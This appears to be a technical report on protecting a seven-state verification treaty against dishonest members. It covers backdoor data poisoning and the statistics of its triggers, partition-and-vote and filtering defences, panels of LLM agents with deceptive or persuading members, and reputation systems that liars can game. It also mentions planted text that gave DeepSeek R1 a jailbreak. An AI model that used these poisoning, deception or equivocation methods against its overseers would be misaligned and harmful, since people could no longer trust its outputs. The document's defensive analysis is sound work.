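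Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model. Let p be the number of poisoned examples and h the number of clean ones. Let q measure how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task without the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model shows a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + b/p + b/(a + qh))

of the hidden behaviour. The constants a and b describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Since the trigger is a small detail of the input, b is much larger than a. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 0.06, so clean data cannot replace a minimum amount of poison. In the experiment, the model needed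 about 500 poisoned examples.

An image classifier comes closer to the seven states' model. Clarke and colleagues gave it 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier then read 9.8 per cent of patched images of other digits as 7. That share rose to 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The classifier nearly always read patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean images, so here the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new cases. By analogy, C's false labels might hide its tunnelling with or without honest data, and honest data might extend the effect to other work that C does with the fan running.

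Most of these experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers had made themselves. The effect was weaker when the clean data was less like the poison, and it often disappeared when the two were unrelated. But the seven states would be pooling closely related data, and the effect was strongest with such data. To vet C, they would need to test a model trained on the whole pool. A model trained on C's recordings alone could show no odd behaviour, even though the same recordings would create a backdoor in the joint model.

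### One model and one vote per member

Instead of pooling their data, the states can train a separate model on each state's recordings and have the seven models vote on each week's readings. C could then poison every recording it owns and still control only one vote, so an attack's success would again depend on how many members are dishonest.

This adapts the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which was designed for a single large data set. That method uses a number computed from each example to assign it to one of many groups, trains one model on each group, and takes the models' most common answer. The seven states should group the data by member instead. Otherwise C's 250 false recordings would be spread across all seven groups and could influence every vote.

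Suppose the winning finding has v votes and the runner-up has w. A dishonest member can at most move its own vote from one to the other, which shortens the lead by two. If r members do this, the count becomes v − r against w + r. The finding therefore stands as long as

r < (v − w)/2.

A vote of 7 to 0 withstands three dishonest members, since the count would still be 4 to 3 if all three switched. A vote of 5 to 2 withstands only one, since two switches would make it 3 to 4.

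| Vote | Lead | Dishonest members it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 to 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

Some of the votes that the states count may come from liars. If the result is 7 to 0, up to three states could have supplied false data without changing the finding. The states can work this out every week without knowing who is honest. No vote among seven states can withstand four liars, so the one-half limit still applies.

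*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. If the fan were loud enough to drown out the digging, models trained on clean data would miss the digging too. The seven models must also be separate from the start. If every state adapted the same downloaded model, a backdoor already in it could survive training on clean data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and corrupt all seven votes.

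Dividing the data into groups leaves each model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into 1,200 groups of about 50. A single model was right 77 per cent of the time on average, but the vote was right 95.9 per cent of the time. The vote was less accurate on 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, at 70.2 per cent with 50 groups and 55.7 per cent with 250. The guarantee also became weaker, because poorly trained models disagree more often and the winning answer leads by fewer votes.

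*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a model needs m clean examples to get a case right, a pool of N examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/m. If that is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as it uses the learning method that needs the least data.

The loss of data can matter even with only seven groups, because each state's recordings come from its own territory, whereas Levine and Feizi's groups were roughly random samples of the same data. If C digs through granite, which only F has done before, F's model may be the only one to recognise it, and its correct alarm would be outvoted 6 to 1. According to the table, two dishonest members could not change that wrong finding, because the guarantee protects a finding from poisoned data whether or not the finding is correct.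 The states could let only models with relevant experience vote, but F would then decide alone, and nothing would protect the others if F lied.

A variant by Levine and Feizi recovers much of the lost accuracy when only the labels might be false. Each model learns the general structure of the data from all the examples without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own group. With the photographs split into 50 groups, this raised accuracy from 70.2 to 90.9 per cent. The variant would suit the seven states if they were sure C's recordings were real and doubted only C's labels. But the other six models still wouldn't learn to recognise tunnelling through granite, since only F has labelled examples of it.

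### Screening the data

The states could also pool their data but screen it first. A filter that caught 99 per cent of poisoned recordings would protect a pool of this size well, because C would have to submit about 25,000 of them to get 250 through, which is more than its whole contribution. But in the language-model example, a member with 22 million documents could easily hide 25,000 false ones. Banerjee and Aarne therefore warn that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison for an attack when the data contains trillions of tokens.

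Filters are also far less accurate against some kinds of poison. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, two filters caught every example of a well-known attack but at most about 6 per cent of a subtler one, even when tailored to it. If C's false recordings were as hard to spot, C would need to submit only 266 to get 250 through. The filters also flagged roughly 4 to 8 per cent of a clean data set, so a similar filter might discard some of F's rare granite recordings. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors.

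Checking the finished model helps in some cases. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned and unpoisoned models direct questions about their preferences and had a second AI model judge whether something was wrong. The second model flagged a problem in every test of a model with an open bias, but also in 30 per cent of tests of an unpoisoned one. The method worked much worse on models that showed the bias only after a trigger. The six honest states would have the same difficulty, because they do not know to test for a fan.

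Provenance records list who supplied each example, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them, along with storage that nobody can secretly alter, but they offer no test of how well such records prevent poisoning. If the other members come to suspect C, they can use the records to find every recording it supplied and retrain the model without those recordings, though the records cannot show that C's label is false. Outside data needs provenance records too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on that text and learned a way for users to get round its safety rules.

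The states should keep these records away from the model. A station name or file format that appears only in C's recordings could serve as a trigger, like the fan. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this. The states could convert all recordings to one format and store the names separately, which would remove accidental marks of origin. The fan's hum would remain because it is part of the signal, and a filter that removed it might also remove the sound of digging.

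## Panels of AI agents with a deceptive member

The seven states could also have AI agents discuss the evidence before voting. Each state would run its own language-model agent, which reads the shared recordings and images, writes an assessment, reads the other six assessments and revises its own. After a few rounds, the agents vote or settle on one number, such as the probability that C is digging, and the result is the panel's finding. A dishonest state controls its agent completely. C can give its agent secret instructions, replace the model or write the messages by hand, and the other states see only the messages.

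The earlier limits on the share of liars, one third for agreeing on a record without signatures and one half for finding the truth, may not apply to a panel of AI agents. The experiments seem to conflict. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that panels often fail to agree even when nobody lies. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found failures with two liars among 17 agents, well inside the one-third limit. Yet *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct answers with six of seven agents malicious. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), four honest agents withstood three liars, but *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) found that one liar among seven could more than halve a panel's accuracy.

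| Study | Models | Task | Agents | Dishonest agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | Agree on a number | 4 to 16 | None | 41.6% of runs succeeded |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Agree on a number | 17 | 2, proposing extreme numbers | 0 to 80% of runs succeeded, depending on settings; 100% after trimming |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | School mathematics | 7 | 6, which were only weaker models | 9 of 10 questions right |
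| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 7 | 3, sending prepared answers | 93.3% right with the best defence |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mostly Mixtral, Llama and WizardLM | Questions about a text | 7 | 1, arguing for a wrong answer | 44.3% right, against 92.8% with no liar |

Most of the conflict disappears once one looks at what the agents had to do and how hard the liars tried.

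### Agreeing on a number

In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. Every round it sends all the others a proposal with a reason, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

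Without liars, agents succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs with the larger model and 15.8 per cent with the smaller one. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. A few lines of ordinary software would succeed every time, for example by adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round. The failures therefore come from how the agents decide, not from a limit on how many dishonest members a group can tolerate.

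The researchers then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model. Success fell, mostly because the panel ran out of time and rarely because it settled on an invalid number. Preventing agreement may be all a liar wants in a verification system, because a panel that never issues a finding serves C almost as well as one that clears it.

Warning the agents about liars can also make honest groups perform worse. When the instructions did not mention possible liars, the larger model's success rate in honest groups rose from 59.1 to 75.4 per cent and agreement took half as long. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes the same effect in panels that choose chess moves. A panel told to watch its members played worse even when all were honest, because it reasoned about trust instead of chess, and its discussion revealed to a real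 impostor what had given it away. Performance recovered fully only when a separate detector silently removed the suspect, but the seven states would then have to trust whoever ran the detector.

### Trimming the proposals

Anand and Pappas used a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of liars. The one-third limit allows up to seven liars in this setup, but the panels often failed with two. More rounds did not reliably help.

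Ordinary software placed between the agents did help. Before an agent sees the last round's proposals, the software deletes the f highest and the f lowest, as the trimmed mean does. The language model, rather than a formula, then chooses the next number from the remaining proposals.

Suppose the seven states' agents are estimating the probability that C is digging. The five honest agents propose 60, 62, 65, 66 and 70 percent, and the two liars propose 0 and 100. Deleting the two lowest and two highest numbers leaves 62, 65 and 66. If both liars propose 0 instead, 60, 62 and 65 remain. The two liars can shift the remaining numbers a little, but not outside the range of the honest estimates.

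With trimming, nearly all runs succeeded. The software also worked without being given the exact number of liars. When set to withstand six, it produced agreement in all ten runs whether there were no liars, two or four, while untrimmed panels reached agreement in 60, 30 and 20 per cent of runs respectively. Trimming helped even the honest panel, probably because the remaining numbers were close together and left the model little to decide.

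The deceptive agents in this experiment pushed towards the ends of the scale, where trimming is bound to remove their estimates. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer liar could stay inside the honest range. They also counted the honest agents as successful if they finished on the same number, whatever it was. As in training, trimming could delete the only correct estimate if F's agent alone recognised tunnelling in granite.

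In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) apply a related rule to choosing between written answers. Evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, and the answer's final score is the geometric median of these score lists, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. On one exam question, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of liars who gave full marks to a dishonest answer and zero to the rest. The panel chose an honest answer when there were up to six liars, but chose the dishonest one when there were seven.

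Seven of 15 agents is still a minority, but a median only limits the error they can cause, and that error can be large enough to change the winner. The choice of median mattered here, because the ordinary median of the total scores that Jo and Park published gives the best honest answer 66 and the dishonest one 39, even with seven liars.

### What the one-third theorem leaves open

Under the 3f + 1 theorem, a panel needs at least 3f + 1 members for the best procedure to withstand any strategy used by f liars. A panel that large fails only if it follows a poor procedure, while a smaller one can succeed only if the liars don't find the strategy that would defeat it.

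In a panel of three, the typical and worst cases can differ widely. Suppose A's agent holds 20, B's holds 80, and C's is the liar. In each round, A and B discard the highest and lowest of the three numbers and adopt the middle one. If C sends 50 to both, both adopt 50 and the panel agrees despite the liar. A thousand runs like this would give a success rate of 100 per cent. But if C sends 20 to A and 80 to B, A keeps 20 and B keeps 80. C can prevent them from ever agreeing by repeating this every round.

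Neither experiment on agreement tested equivocation, in which a liar sends different messages to different agents. Berdoz and colleagues forbade it, and Anand and Pappas had every agent broadcast a single proposal. The one-third limit on liars depends on equivocation, so success beyond that limit is unsurprising in such a setting.

The sensible course for the seven states is to leave agreement entirely to ordinary software rather than have the agents reach it through conversation. The software can run Byzantine agreement on what each agent submitted and then apply a fixed rule such as the median. The agents need only judge the evidence.

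### Answers an agent can check

Judging evidence is a different task from reaching agreement, and the one-half limit applies to it only when there is no evidence besides the members' reports. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem itself may reject a wrong answer even when most of the panel supports it.

This explains part of the result with six malicious agents out of seven, but the weakness of the malicious agents explains more. The six agents that Zheng and colleagues call malicious ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and answered the questions normally, while the seventh ran the better GPT-4o-mini. The researchers picked ten questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one badly. When every agent could communicate with every other, 62.9 per cent of all first answers were correct. If the stronger agent was always right, the other six must still have been right about 57 per cent of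 the time, which makes them a poor model of C.

In another version, with small Llama models, only one first answer in seven was correct on average, but a fully connected panel still finished with the right answer to all ten questions. The panel chose the answer with the highest confidence, which a classifier estimated from the activity inside each model. This method depends on evidence that the members don't control. C would have to let the others look inside its agent and satisfy them that this was the agent it was really using.

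A simpler version asks each agent to state its own confidence, which a liar can exaggerate. Lee and colleagues tested this with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and a liar that always claimed complete confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 50 per cent after they talked to the others. The researchers' alternative is for each agent to do its own scoring:

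1. The agent scores every answer it receives, and its own.
2. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it scores below its own.
3. It answers again, using the answers that remain.

With this method, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 78 per cent. In a harder test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three liars. After six rounds, the honest agents were right 93.3 per cent of the time when they used their own scoring and 10 per cent when they used self-reported confidence. But each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four to three. Even with the better method, discussion made the panel less accurate than that vote would have been.

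The deceptive agents in that test only replayed prepared answers from a weaker model. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a model trained to persuade cut the honest agents' accuracy from about 68 to 25 per cent. The scoring method of Lee and colleagues raised it only to 37 per cent, and a form of trimming to 46. Training the honest agents against an earlier version of the persuader worked better, raising their accuracy under attack to 69 per cent. It is unclear how well this training would work against a persuader with a quite different style.

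Agents that are only instructed to lie do much less harm. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of five GPT-4o agents colluded on a wrong answer. The panel's answer changed from right to wrong on 28.3 per cent of the tasks it had otherwise solved, and only 3.3 per cent of honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. The colluders would have won a majority vote, but they usually lost because a separate agent, the orchestrator, read all five responses and wrote the final answer. The states could also use an orchestrator, but a state that controlled it could ignore the panel and write its own finding.

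### Evidence that only some agents hold

The other six agents could solve a mathematics problem for themselves, but they cannot work out C's grid load, and panels do far worse when members cannot find the answer independently.

In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, three agents read a long text and passed arguments to three more, which passed theirs to a final agent that answered a question about the text without having seen it. Each of the first six agents had only part of the text. Only one of the seven agents was deceptive, but it was in the second group and so supplied a third of what the final agent read. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent, not far above the 37.9 per cent the final agent scored with no help. When the agents could all read the whole text, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4 to 87.8 per cent, although that test also used a different final model.

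Removing the deceptive agent raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though the panel also lost that agent's part of the text, so the missing evidence did less harm than the deception. A practical defence, which doesn't require knowing which agent is deceptive, sorted the arguments into two groups by similarity and dropped the smaller group. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 82 per cent. The method relies on honest arguments resembling one another, so it might drop the argument of an honest agent with unusual evidence.

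Newer models have the same weakness. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of five agents running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5 on 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough to work out where the object ended up. One agent, the key witness, saw the last move. When all five were honest, at least three of the other four found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the key witness lied about the last move, this fell to 14.2 per cent. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location and half in no majority.

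One liar in five is within both classical limits. The liar still succeeded because it had seen evidence that no other agent had. The honest agents then did much of the spreading, citing the false account to one another and repeating it even after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities rarer but did not help the panel find the truth. The same would probably hold for the seven states. Agents that know nothing about C's grid can make the panel more cautious about the 40 megawatts C reports, but they cannot supply the true figure of 90.

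### Errors that the agents share

Honest agents may also make the same mistakes, because developers train their models on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The rate was higher for models from the same company, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second, so most of the agreement has some other cause.

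Studies disagree about how much it helps to mix models from different suppliers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing suppliers among the strongest models, but they did find a benefit from mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the number of effectively independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. This did not make up for the weaker models' poorer judgment, as the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for three of the strong models alone.

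A dishonest member can exploit errors that the agents share, so a panel can be wrong even if none of its agents lies. In Kohli's tests, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. If the states use commercial models, C can run the same ones in private and look for kinds of digging that all of them misread. It could then dig in that way and let its own agent report honestly.

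Discussion can make the problem worse. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of debate improved the majority's accuracy only a little and made the agents unanimously wrong more often. Over twelve rounds, the number of effectively independent voters fell. The seven states should at least record each agent's assessment before it reads the others'. If six agents start out divided and then all adopt the view of C's agent, their agreement adds little evidence beyond C's own claim.

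### Small models and simple tasks

The experiments on agreement used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current systems. In the game by Berdoz and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded four times as often as the 8-billion one, so a current model might well agree nearly every time. But capability may not be enough. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared seven models whose agents wanted different outcomes. In a network of tight clusters with few links between them, GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reached consensus only when they could exchange messages.

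A larger model can also make a liar more damaging. When Wolf and colleagues asked panels to answer general questions, a liar running a 405-billion-parameter model lowered the panel's score by 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 for a liar running an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger final model reduced the damage on the reading task but not on the general questions. These results don't show which side gains when everyone has a better model. Yan and colleagues tested current model families, but with step-by-step reasoning set low or switched off, and more reasoning might have exposed some of the lies.

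Many of the samples are also tiny. A panel that succeeds 74 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten runs of a test, so a perfect score over ten runs or ten questions is not enough evidence for a treaty that needs near certainty.

The largest gap in these experiments is in their tasks. They used number games, which have no true answer, and mathematics problems, whose answers an agent can verify. None tested a question like whether C is digging, where there is a true answer but the agents can only partly check it from noisy recordings and images, and the opponent has months to prepare. The seven states could run such a test themselves on old cases with known causes. One team would play the liar, and could practise on copies of the other states' agents and send each agent a different story.

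## Trust scores built from past reports

Most of the methods so far assess each week's reports without considering the members' earlier ones. The seven states hold years of reports from one another, and they could give more weight to a state whose reports have usually proved right. *Trustworthy Sensor Networks* (Ganeriwal and Srivastava, 2004) describes a way to do this for networks of small, cheap sensors. An enemy who captures such a sensor also gets its cryptographic keys and can validly sign false readings, so the other sensors can judge it only by its behavior.

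In this framework, a member's reputation is the record of how it has behaved, and trust is the prediction others make from that record about what the member will do next.

### Counting good and bad reports

Each sensor runs a monitor, or watchdog, that compares a neighbour's reports with what it expects and marks them good or bad. Suppose F reports 49 tremors in a week when the other stations' counts suggest between 44 and 56. The monitor marks the report as good, whereas it would mark a report of 751 as bad. After r good reports and s bad ones, the member's trust score is

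(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this formula for online trade. The system assumes that each member has a fixed but unknown chance of reporting correctly, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Reports turn this uniform distribution into a beta distribution, which narrows as they accumulate, and the score is its mean. A newcomer scores 1/2. One good report raises the score to 2/3, but a member with 19 good reports and 9 bad ones also scores 2/3. The second member's score is based on much more evidence, so one more report would hardly change it.

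A sensor uses a neighbour's data only if the neighbour's score is above a threshold. Ganeriwal and Srivastava would set the threshold higher for detecting intruders than for finding the highest temperature in a room. They do not distinguish deliberately false data from the errors of a broken instrument. A brief fault barely lowers a sensor's score, but a lasting one eventually causes its neighbours to stop using its data. This would be a sensible way for the seven states to deal with D's drifting clock.

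Ganeriwal, Balzano and Srivastava (2008), in *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks*, turned the idea into software for small sensor computers called motes. They tested it on a laboratory network, in simulations, and on sensor readings from the James Reserve, a nature reserve in California. Sensors in such places mostly fail by accident, but the seven states face an opponent that can plan for years.

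An instrument can also earn a good score while someone manipulates the scene it records. Ganeriwal and Srivastava give the example of someone putting a heat source next to a thermometer. C could likewise set off real quarry blasts whenever it digs. Every station would report the tremors accurately and every score would rise, yet the model might still miss the tunnel. Ganeriwal and Srivastava suggest combining different kinds of sensor, since a heat source that distorts a thermometer's reading will not falsify a camera's image.

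### One lie after 98 honest reports

Suppose C reports honestly for 98 weeks and then, in the week that it starts the plant, sends a false, quiet recording. C's score before the lie is 99/100, or 0.990. Even if the monitor recognises the lie, the score falls only to 99/101, or 0.980.

The framework therefore gives older reports less weight. Before adding a new report, the software multiplies both r and s by a factor w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.9, a report counts about half as much after seven weeks, and even a perfect record never counts as more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 good reports.

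| C's record | No fading | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 good reports | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.750 |
| Then one lie | 0.980 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Then ten more good reports | 0.982 | 0.888 | 0.750 |

Fading makes the score respond faster to repeated lies. Without fading, C's score falls below a threshold of 0.8 only after 24 lies in a row. With w = 0.9 it takes two lies, and with w = 0.5 it takes one. But with w = 0.5, a single week of bad data is enough to put an honest state below the threshold. Faster fading also lets the score recover sooner, and when w is 0.5, ten good weeks remove almost all of the lie's effect.

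Whatever the value of w, the score falls only after the monitor has recognised the lie. When C submits its false recording, the states therefore still weigh it by the score C has earned up to then, 0.990 or 0.917. A member can report honestly until the event that the treaty exists to catch, and then lie. If nobody can check the report, as with C's grid load, the monitor may even count the lie as another good report.

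The beta model hides this difficulty because it assumes that a member's chance of behaving well stays the same over time (ElSalamouny 2009). Under that assumption, a score of 0.99 means that the next report has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The assumption is fair for a seismometer but poor for C, which told the truth for 98 weeks because it had nothing to hide. Those weeks are hardly evidence of what C will report once it has a plant.

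Ganeriwal and Srivastava concede that a clever adversary could take over a sensor with a high reputation and exploit that reputation. They suggest periodically sending trusted devices to check the others, which for the seven states would mean an inspectorate with its own instruments. For networks where little happens, they propose staging events so that members can judge one another's reports. An inspector could set off a small explosion of known size without warning and see which states report it. But C can pass any test that it recognises as a test, and honestly reporting someone else's explosion does C no harm.

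If C wants to lie more than once, it can mix true and false reports and keep its score above 0.8 indefinitely. It can lie in almost one report out of five if there is no fading, or one out of twelve if w is 0.9. Fading is therefore a useful defence against regular cheating, though designers disagree about it. Srinivasan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, in *Reputation and Trust-based Systems for Ad Hoc and Sensor Networks*, describe a system called CORE that gives old evidence more weight, so that a brief fault does not ruin a long good record. This would also protect the score of a member that reports honestly for a long time before lying.

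CORE also merges a member's scores for different tasks into one, so a member can offset bad conduct in one task with good conduct in the others. The seven states should keep separate scores for seismic recordings, grid loads and satellite images. Otherwise C could gain credibility for its grid reports by supplying excellent satellite images of other countries.

### Praise and accusation at second hand

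Scores take a long time to build if each member relies only on what it has seen itself. Members can speed this up by sharing their opinions of one another, but then two liars can praise each other, or a rival can falsely accuse an honest member.

Ganeriwal and Srivastava's framework gives more weight to opinions from members with good reputations, and passes on only positive opinions. This rules out false accusations, but B can no longer warn the others about C, and C and an accomplice can still praise each other. CONFIDANT, a system for mobile networks, originally passed on only negative opinions, which prevented false praise and allowed warnings but also allowed false accusations. Srinivasan and colleagues add that members may keep quiet about misconduct for fear of retaliation. Small states with powerful neighbours could have the same fear.

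A deviation test allows members to share both kinds of opinion. *DRBTS*, by Srinivasan, Teitelbaum and Wu, applies one to beacons that give other sensors location information. A member accepts an opinion only if it is close to the member's own. Suppose B scores C at 0.9, F reports a score of 0.75 for C, and the largest permitted difference is 0.2. B accepts the report and, if it gives its own score 80 per cent of the weight, lowers C's score to 0.87. If F reports 0.2 instead, B ignores the report and lowers its score for F.

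This test may punish the first member to discover a lie. Srinivasan, Teitelbaum and Wu argue that this does not happen in their network because all the neighbours overhear the same broadcast. But among the seven states, B's seismometer may be the only one close enough to expose a false recording from C, and B's warning would then look like slander to everyone else.

False reports can also pass the test if they lower a score gradually. If F always reports a score 0.2 below B's current one, each report lowers B's score for C by 0.04. Ten such reports lower it from 0.9 to 0.5 unless B's own observations raise it again. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2005), in *Analysis of a reputation system for mobile ad-hoc networks with liars*, found that a system of this kind has a tipping point, and that lying affects the scores only on one side of it. They calculated the critical values with an approximation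 and checked them by simulation.

Seven states with allies and rivals could plausibly praise or accuse each other falsely, but they can avoid most of this problem by not sharing opinions. If they use Byzantine agreement, every honest state already has the same list of reports and can compute every score from it. To lower C's score, E would then have to submit false measurements that contradict C's, and one set of false measurements has little effect if the monitor bases its expected value on the median of several stations.

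### Estimating the truth and the weights together

The monitor needs some idea of the truth before it can mark a report as good. If that idea comes from the members' own reports, the scores depend on the estimate and the estimate depends on the scores. Iterative filtering computes both together. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, use these steps:

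1. Give every member the same weight.
2. For each week, take the weighted average of the members' reports as the estimate.
3. For each member, average the squared differences between its reports and the estimates. Call the result d.
4. Set each member's new weight to c − d, where c is a constant large enough to prevent negative weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the true count is 50 every week, six states report 50, and E always reports 80. The largest possible squared difference is 30² = 900, so c can be 900.

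| Pass | E's share of the weight | Estimate | d for an honest state | d for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 54.3 | 18.4 | 661 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 51.3 | 1.7 | 824 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 50.4 | 0.2 | 875 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 50.1 | 0.02 | 892 |

Each pass moves the estimate away from E, which makes E look worse and reduces its weight further. The median would have given 50 at once. Iterative filtering is more useful when honest stations differ in accuracy. *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2014) proves that if the stations' errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have known sizes, the best weight for each station is inversely proportional to its average squared error. A station that is typically wrong by 2 tremors should then count 25 times as much as one that is typically wrong by 10. Nobody knows these error sizes in advance,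 so iterative filtering estimates them from the reports.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren sketch a proof that their procedure always settles on a single answer if c is large enough. They tested it on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, to which they added 237 false raters, making one rater in five false. When the false raters chose scores at random, the films' estimated scores shifted by a total of 182, compared with 259 for plain averaging. When the false raters gave every film except one favourite the lowest score, the total was 267, compared with 638 for plain averaging. The method reduced the damage by about 30% in the first test and 58% in the second, but a good deal remained.

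It also has a gap that would help C. If only one member reports on something, the estimate equals that member's report, so the difference is zero even if the report is false. C's false grid loads would therefore lower its average difference and increase the weight of its seismic reports, unless the states scored the two kinds of report separately.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren consider cheaters who rate some films honestly to earn trust and then misrate a target. They argue that such cheaters would have to submit more ratings of the target than honest raters do, and that a search for coordinated ratings would expose them. That may be right for popular films, but there are no honest reports on C's own grid, so C needs no accomplices to outnumber them.

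### A colluder that matches the average

Members that coordinate can exploit iterative filtering. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani et al., 2015) shows that several versions of the method withstand collusion much better than plain averaging but still fail against a more sophisticated attack. The danger is easy to see in a version that sets each weight to 1/d.

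Suppose the true count is 50 and A, B, C and D report it honestly. E and F report 110, and G reports 70. The average of the seven is (4 × 50 + 2 × 110 + 70)/7 = 70, which is what G reported. In the first pass, d is 400 for each honest state, 1,600 for E and F, and zero for G. G's weight 1/d is therefore unlimited, the next estimate is again 70, and the procedure stops. E and F give up their own weight to move the average to G's report, which is the same trick that Krum avoids in training. G does not have to predict the average exactly, since the procedure would have settled on 71 if G had reported 71.

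The median would have been 50. De Kerchove and Van Dooren had already noted that weights of 1/d can lead to more than one stable answer. In this example, both 50 and 70 are stable, and the procedure reaches 70 because it starts from the plain average. The 2015 remedy is to start from a better initial estimate. Rezvani and colleagues report that this makes the methods robust to collusion, more accurate and faster. Here, starting from the median would be enough to reach 50.

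With weights of c − d, the procedure reaches the same answer from any starting point, but that answer can still be wrong. When c is 3,600, the largest squared difference between any two of the reports, the procedure settles at about 61.

The 2014 report by Rezvani and colleagues adds another defence, which tests whether each sensor's errors look like ordinary random noise and removes the sensors whose errors do not. A member like G, whose reports follow the group's average too closely, might stand out in this test. An attacker who knew about the test could add some noise, but that would make the attack less precise.

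### When most contributors lie

Truth discovery methods estimate the truth from conflicting sources. In *RDPP-TD*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) study truth discovery for crowdsensing, in which a platform pays people to collect readings with their phones. Their method weights each contributor by the product of two numbers. The first depends on how close the person's current reading is to the estimate. The second is the person's reputation, which is the share of their past readings that came close to the estimates at the time.

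The researchers simulated groups of 10, 20 and 30 contributors using weather data from Chinese cities. Between 20 and 80 per cent of each group colluded by sending similar false values. The table shows the quality of the estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two of the reputations that the researchers gave the colluders.

| Colluding share | Colluders' reputation 0.2 | Colluders' reputation 0.5 |
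|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.976 | 0.913 |
| 80% | 0.820 | 0.413 |

The median and the plain average both scored below 0.4 at the higher colluding shares. Reputation can beat the one-half limit because past conduct is evidence beyond the current reports. With scores, what matters is the liars' share of the total weight. Suppose a fraction p of the members lies, and let a be the liars' average score and b the honest members' average score. Leaving aside the weight for closeness, the liars hold more than half the total when

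p × a > (1 − p) × b.

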